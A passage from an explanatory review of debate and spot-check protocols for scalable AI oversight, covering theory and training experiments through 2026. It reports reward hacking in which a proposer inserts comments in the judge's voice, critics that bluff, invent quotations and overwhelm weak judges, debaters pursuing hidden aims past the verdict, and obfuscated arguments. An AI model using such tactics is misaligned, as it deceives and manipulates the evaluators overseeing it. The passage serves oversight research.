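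The judge must not let the prover change its list after seeing which entries the judge will check. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover could also use one version of the early answers to justify the result and another to justify the later questions.

Chen and colleagues prevent this with a *checksum*, a string calculated from the list. Before any checks, the prover sends one checksum for each level of questions. The questions in a level depend only on answers from earlier levels. A toy checksum for five yes-or-no answers is the number of yeses and the sum of their positions. If the correct answers are yes, no, yes, yes, no, the checksum is (3, 8). Changing one answer gives a different checksum for each position, namely (2, 7), (4, 10), (2, 5), (2, 4) or (4, 13). Once the prover has sent (2, 5), the only matching list with at most one error is yes, no, no, yes, no. The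 list no, yes, yes, no, no also matches, but it has three errors, and spot checks are good at exposing lists with many errors. Chen and colleagues use error-correcting codes to get the same property for long lists.

These checksums grow with ε times the length of the list, so the judge's computer still has a lot to process, even though people answer few questions. A second version replaces the checksums with a short cryptographic hash of the list, but a prover with enough computing power could cheat by breaking the hash.

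*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a method that needs neither. It resembles the cross-examination of saved copies that Barnes and Christiano used against ambiguous language. The judge saves the prover's state just after the prover works out its list. To read an entry, the judge restores that state and asks for the entry. The prover cannot tell which other entries the judge has read, so it can do no better than if it had written the list down in advance.

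| Protocol | What holds the prover to its list | Questions for people | Provers it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, with d levels of questions | checksums | about d/ε, times logarithmic factors | any |
| Chen and colleagues, cryptographic version | a hash of the list | 2/ε | those that cannot break the hash |
| Guan and colleagues | rewinding | on the order of 1/ε | any that the judge can fully rewind |

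In the rewinding protocol, the judge's running time after a reusable preparatory step depends almost entirely on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε. Guan and colleagues require robustness only for the input in question, so a vote of 600 to 400 meets this requirement even though the same rule would be fragile in a closer vote. They tested the protocol on computations with between 256 and about 67 million questions, all answered by the digit classifier that served as the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. The median number of checks needed to keep the chance of error at or below 2⁻⁴⁰ was about 76. At ε = 5%, the same error limit would take about 540 checks, so the test computations must have been much more robust than that value of ε implies.

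The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere the judge does not restore, such as an outside server. The prover could then record which entries the judge has already read and adapt the others.

### Robustness and stability

Prover-estimator debate requires stability, which limits how far small errors in the subclaims can change the conclusion at each split. Robustness applies to the whole computation, which is ε-robust if its conclusion survives errors in up to a fraction ε of its ℓ answers. Li and colleagues derive stability from robustness by giving each answer a weight. The constant ρ is the smallest total weight for which every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion weighs at least 1. If each answer in an ε-robust computation has a weight of 1/(εℓ), any set that reverses the conclusion has more than εℓ members and so weighs more than 1. The total weight is 1/ε,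 so a computation that withstands 5% errors has a ρ of at most 20 if it is treated as a single split.

The translation does not work in the other direction, because stability allows some answers to matter more than others. Suppose a report contains 1,000 judgements, but its conclusion depends only on a majority of three expert reviews, all favourable. Two of the three would have to be wrong to reverse it. Giving each review a weight of 1/2 and everything else a weight of 0 yields ρ = 1.5. But two errors are 0.2% of the answers, so a judge who checks entries uniformly at random needs about 500 checks to find an error, compared with one or two for a judge who knows which reviews matter.

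The difference grows with each layer of an argument. In the vote of 12 drug studies, eight were in favour. If each study's reliability rests on a similar vote, and so on for three levels, there are 1,728 leaves. A dishonest prover can reverse the conclusion with two errors at each level, or eight false leaves in all. Uniform checks therefore need about 216 attempts to find a false leaf, while the weighted choices of Li and colleagues need about 4³ = 64.

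Both conditions exclude long arguments in which every step must be correct. A 1,000-step proof of this kind has a ρ of 1,000 and fails if even one answer is wrong, so spot checks help the honest side in the RSA example no more than prover-estimator debate did.

Prover-estimator debate gives no answer when stability fails, as Buhl and colleagues point out, whereas spot checks can approve a false answer when robustness fails. If a judge assumes ε = 5% but the result depends on a single answer out of 1,000, 40 checks miss an error in that answer 96% of the time. Somebody therefore has to establish that a task is robust before relying on the verdict. Chen and colleagues leave the question of which realistic tasks qualify to future work.

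Li and colleagues also consider the two frameworks as a whole incomparable. In the single-prover protocol, the judge starts with a complete description of the computation, and the honest prover carries out all of it. The protocol therefore does not cover arguments too long to write in full, a limit it shares with doubly-efficient debate. In recursive debate, the debaters work out the argument as they go and expand only the disputed branch.

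### The game with one player

In the influence diagram, the opponent's decision node disappears and a chance node takes its place:

x → A → J → R, with K → J

Here x is the task, A the prover's list of answers, K the random choice of entries to check, J the verdict and R the prover's reward. Further arrows run from x and A to J where the calculation needs them. Suppose the prover receives 1 if the judge accepts and −1 otherwise. With ε = 5% and 40 checks, the prover receives at most about −0.74 on average for a false claim, while it receives 1 for a true one.

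This result holds even if the prover is logically omniscient. A prover with unlimited computation can work out every correct answer, but it cannot work out K, because K does not follow from anything it has observed. The diagram represents this correctly by having no information link from K to A. It also shows why the checksum is needed. Without a commitment, there would be a link from K to A, and the prover could give correct answers to the 40 questions that the judge checks and false ones elsewhere. However, the diagram does not show robustness, because the arrows would be the same for a chain of 1,000 links, where the prover would get away with its lie 96% of the time.

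All of these guarantees concern the verdict. Holland and colleagues describe how a debater can pursue other aims without affecting the verdict, by making small shifts in the probabilities it states. They model a debater that maximises Φ + λΨ, where Φ measures success in the debate, Ψ measures some other effect of the transcript, such as the number of bits it reveals about a separate hypothesis, and λ is the weight the debater gives to that effect. Doubling the shift roughly quadruples the information revealed in each round, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds until the hypothesis is fully revealed. In an influence diagram, this debater has a second utility node, with an arrow from the transcript that bypasses the verdict. Making the judge more accurate does not remove that arrow, and letting the opponent challenge a persistent drift in the stated probabilities limits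 only this strategy.

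## Debate training experiments up to 2026, and what they leave untested

Theorems about debate describe what the best strategies would achieve, but only experiments can show whether training finds those strategies. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that debates in 2023 and 2024 helped judges when the debaters were skilled humans or had information the judge lacked, but gave mixed results otherwise. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters raised judge accuracy by four percentage points. By late 2026, several groups had trained stronger models to debate or had optimised the models' statements in other ways.

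An experiment on obfuscated arguments needs a claim that both debaters can recognise as false, supported by an argument whose flaw neither can locate. It also has to record why the judge went wrong. The dishonest debater wins by persuasion if the judge ignores the real flaw after the honest debater names it, and by obfuscation if the honest debater cannot name it. The verdict is wrong in both cases, so the judge's accuracy does not distinguish them.

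### Prover-estimator debate with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play a version of prover-estimator debate. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. The prover defended one answer. At the end of each debate, two larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks.

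Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. Every round, the estimator adjusted its probabilities to reduce the penalty (y − p)², where p is its probability for a subclaim and y is 1 if the judging models label the subclaim true and 0 if they label it false. Every fifth round, the prover learned from its rewards, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour.

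Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6 with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest trained for four days. In a sample debate from the three-billion version, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator's probabilities stayed near 0.5 at every level, even though its prompt contained the passage.

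Guan and Hou conclude that incentives can favour honesty in equilibrium even when a network cannot learn to follow them by gradual adjustment. They call the failure structural, not merely a result of model size. But the limitations they list suggest a simpler explanation: the models were small, the trees were shallow, and incoherent subclaims made the rewards noisy. A prover whose behaviour barely changes has not tried the strategies that the incentives would reward or punish, so the experiment cannot show what behaviour those incentives would produce. Larger models do change their behaviour a great deal when trained on simpler forms of debate.

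The experiment also gave the estimator an easier task than the theory does. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the estimator has to learn from the game's payoffs. In the experiment, it learned from labels that exist only if some outside model can settle the subclaims, so they would not be available for an obfuscated argument.

Guan and Hou acknowledge that they built no arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. Their shallow trees left out the long chains of dependent subclaims in which obfuscation arises. Their result therefore bears on the safety case's claim that training comes close to an equilibrium, but gives no evidence about whether a dishonest prover could hide a flaw at that equilibrium.

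### Training before a weaker judge

Other experiments dropped the recursion. In these, a *proposer* writes a complete solution, a *critic* comments on it, and a model acting as judge decides whether the solution's final answer is correct. These experiments aim to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a system learns to earn reward by exploiting mistakes in how its trainers measure success. A model judge makes many such mistakes, and a system trained against it long enough tends to find them.

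Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both proposer and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The model could reason privately before each statement. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the proposer gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run.

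| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge and training on correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The judge itself solved 66.7% of the same problems, so the trained model scored higher than the judge in each case.

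A gain of two points is small. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate reached the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The critic had a clearer effect after the peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The proposer learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of an opponent. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters for tasks without known answers, where trainers could not tell when to stop.

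The result depended on keeping the critic brief. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate with long critiques that the judge found convincing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the proposer's accuracy also collapsed in these runs. The researchers then imposed limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer critiques. Even with limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that the solution had a catastrophic flaw.

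Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved the same way as a critic told to make the strongest case against the solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this behaviour because a user would see only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts. However, they worry that a limit that stops the critic from overwhelming the judge may also stop it from explaining a subtle flaw.

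Training also overrode instructions to be dishonest. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, it did so at first, at one point writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. But solving the problem was an easier way to win, and the proposer's accuracy recovered to about the usual level. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a goal learned in training.

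In July 2026 another team found that the share of correct solutions rose during training, but the critic made the judge's verdicts worse. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and in a longer version of the debate it called a solution correct in its first statement and wrong in its last. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the debaters could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why the team limited the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit.

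Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse, because the proposer has an incentive to solve the problem correctly as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later, under the critic's influence, only 20% and 5%. The judge now rejects 80% of correct solutions, up from 10%. But it accepts correct solutions four times as often as wrong ones, so the proposer still has that incentive.

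Such tactics work better against a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. When the proposer was allowed to reply, its accuracy recovered almost to the level reached under the normal judge, though its replies also contained capital letters and accusations. Under the normal judge, allowing a reply had not helped.

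None of these experiments tests hidden flaws. The critic can examine the entire solution before commenting, much as the honest side can in doubly-efficient debate. The judge also rules on the final answer and not on the reasoning, so a critic can solve the problem independently and show that the answer is wrong without finding the faulty step.

A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closer to testing for obfuscated arguments. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy for the critic to learn from. Another possible reason is that the critic could often tell that an answer was wrong but could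 not find the error in the solution, which would be a mild form of the obfuscated arguments problem described in 2020. They did not analyse these critiques in detail, so the cause is unknown. Comparing the critiques with errors marked by a mathematician would help identify it.

The researchers planned for this situation in one of the critic's prompts. They told the critic not to call a solution correct if it could find no mistake, because "isolating the mistake is difficult, and you may have missed it." Instead, the critic was to tell the judge which part of the solution deserved the most attention, which it could only guess if the argument was obfuscated.

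### How much a better critic adds

If debate works by exposing flaws that are hard to find, a more skilful critic should help. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this using *best-of-N* sampling, without training any model. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, about 52,500 texts in total, at a cost of roughly $500. A weaker judge scored the debates. Choosing the highest-scoring of n solutions imitates training the proposer, and choosing the most damaging of m critiques imitates training the critic.

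On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 test, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the loss of accuracy on programming problems and also helped with formal proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques made no significant difference on any of the three kinds of problem. Replies from the proposer improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs, where letting the proposer think for longer worked better.

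This seems to conflict with the DeepMind results. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer was no better than no critic, and they concluded that training both was essential. Different methods may explain the conflict. Best-of-N selects among solutions the model would already write for one problem, whereas reinforcement learning can discover a trick that works on every problem, like imitating the judge's voice, which a fixed critic may never counter. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation of its method and warns that its sample was too small to detect modest benefits from a better critic.

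The debaters in that study had no private reasoning, so a critic would announce a flaw, realise that it was not one, announce another, and only then reach a real mistake. By that time the judge had little reason to believe the critic. A critic with private reasoning could avoid this by searching for flaws before speaking.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* also suggests that an opponent mainly restrains the proposer. It repeats the 2018 image game with a judge that sees four of an image's 36 cells, and compares debate with *consultancy*, in which one agent argues for an answer without an opponent. "Quantilized" refers to a way of setting how hard the agents optimise. Against a judge that did not learn, a consultant that optimised harder named the wrong class more often, with losses of 3.1% to 22.8% depending on the images. Debate's results stayed steady, but were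 never more than 2.9% better than those of a consultant that revealed cells at random. When the judge also learned, debate and consultancy worked about equally well.

The agents in this game found their best moves by exhaustive search, so they are close to the unlimited players in the theory and could find any flaw. A debate of this kind can show how debaters exploit a judge's errors, but not what happens when a debater's search fails.

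### Judges who check and judges who believe

Other studies tested whether a critic helps a weak judge, without training any models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree or disagree with the proposer. Across five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, debate beat consultancy in three, by 7 to 16 points, and made no difference in two. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, added mathematics problems and found that debate helped in five of eight cases.

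They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of one score for recognising correct answers and another for recognising wrong ones. It penalises a judge who approves every answer. If 60.8% of answers are correct, such a judge is right 60.8% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Answer and proposer's defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
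| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

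The measured benefit of debate depends on the baseline. In the second mathematics row, debate beats consultancy by 6.4 points but does no better than showing the judge the answer alone. The proposer's defence of its own work had misled the judge, and the critic only made up for that. A commenter objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree. In reply, the researchers reported plain accuracy, which rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five successful cases.

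Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Even the better judges often followed the critic. In one Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop occurs because the problems critics get wrong are harder.

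An obfuscated argument could satisfy the first condition and still defeat debate. The honest debater can be certain that the claim is false, which makes it a far better classifier than the judge, yet be unable to give the judge a faulty step to check. In this format the judge could trust the critic's opinion, because the critic gains nothing by disagreeing with a correct answer. The judge can't do this if the critic is rewarded for every rejection. In the DeepMind runs, such a critic learned to object to nearly everything, so its opinion alone carried almost no information. Elasky and colleagues state that their experiments do not address obfuscated arguments.

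Letting the judge check a few facts does not necessarily help. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, two 70-billion-parameter Llama models debated questions about invented countries. Both debaters had a page of facts about the country, but the judge could only ask a few factual questions of another model that had the page.

| Queries allowed | Dishonest wins, 70-billion judge | Dishonest wins, 8-billion judge |
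|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

In a smaller test with 20 queries, the larger judge made no mistakes. With fewer queries it made new errors, about 60% of them because the fact-checking model contradicted a true statement by the honest debater, often over a detail the page did not mention. The smaller judge usually erred by confirming a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and concluding that the dishonest side was right. A judge makes a similar mistake when it accepts an obfuscated argument after checking one true leaf. But the honest debater here had every relevant fact on one page and could have explained why the statement was irrelevant.

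### The failure that experiments have not produced

A designer who drew a judge-centred diagram in 2019 would have had reason to expect the kinds of failure seen in these experiments. The critic can gain only through the verdict, which gives it an incentive to shout, bluff and plead with the judge. The diagram would not show the word limit used as a remedy in 2026, though, because the limit restricts the critic's strategies without changing any arrows.

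Obfuscation remains almost untested. A literature search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that plants a flaw neither debater can find. This is a serious gap for anyone relying on debate, because Buhl and colleagues call obfuscated arguments the primary failure mode for their claim that debate reaches the same answers as a full human evaluation would. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, calls for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could succeed by using obfuscated arguments.

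Guan and Hou propose building up to such a test in stages. They would begin with subclaims that a program can check, so that the rewards are reliable, and discard splits whose parts are irrelevant to the claim being split. They would train the estimator alone until its probabilities were accurate, then let the prover learn too, at a slower pace. Once this worked, they would introduce deep trees with hidden flaws and with branches that differ greatly in how hard they are to check. They would report how often the debaters expose the hidden flaws as well as how often the final answer is right.

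The experimenter has to know where the flaw is while neither debater does. The trapdoor method of 2024 offers one way to arrange this. The experimenter could multiply two large primes and have the dishonest debater claim that none of 1,000 ranges contains a factor of the product. Only the experimenter would know which range to challenge. The experimenter could then repeat some of the debates the honest debater lost, this time telling it the right range. A win would show that it had lacked only the location of the flaw, and another loss would show that the judge was at fault.

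Number puzzles could compare protocols in this way, but they would not show how often the problem arises in ordinary subjects, such as the physics that worried Barnes and Christiano. To test that with current models, researchers would have to train a dishonest debater to write long arguments for wrong answers in a field such as mechanics, then have independent experts locate the errors, with far more time than the debaters had. If strong critics find most of those errors quickly, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, as Barnes came to think possible. If the critics reliably reject the conclusions but pick the wrong steps, the problem described in 2020 will have appeared in trained systems.
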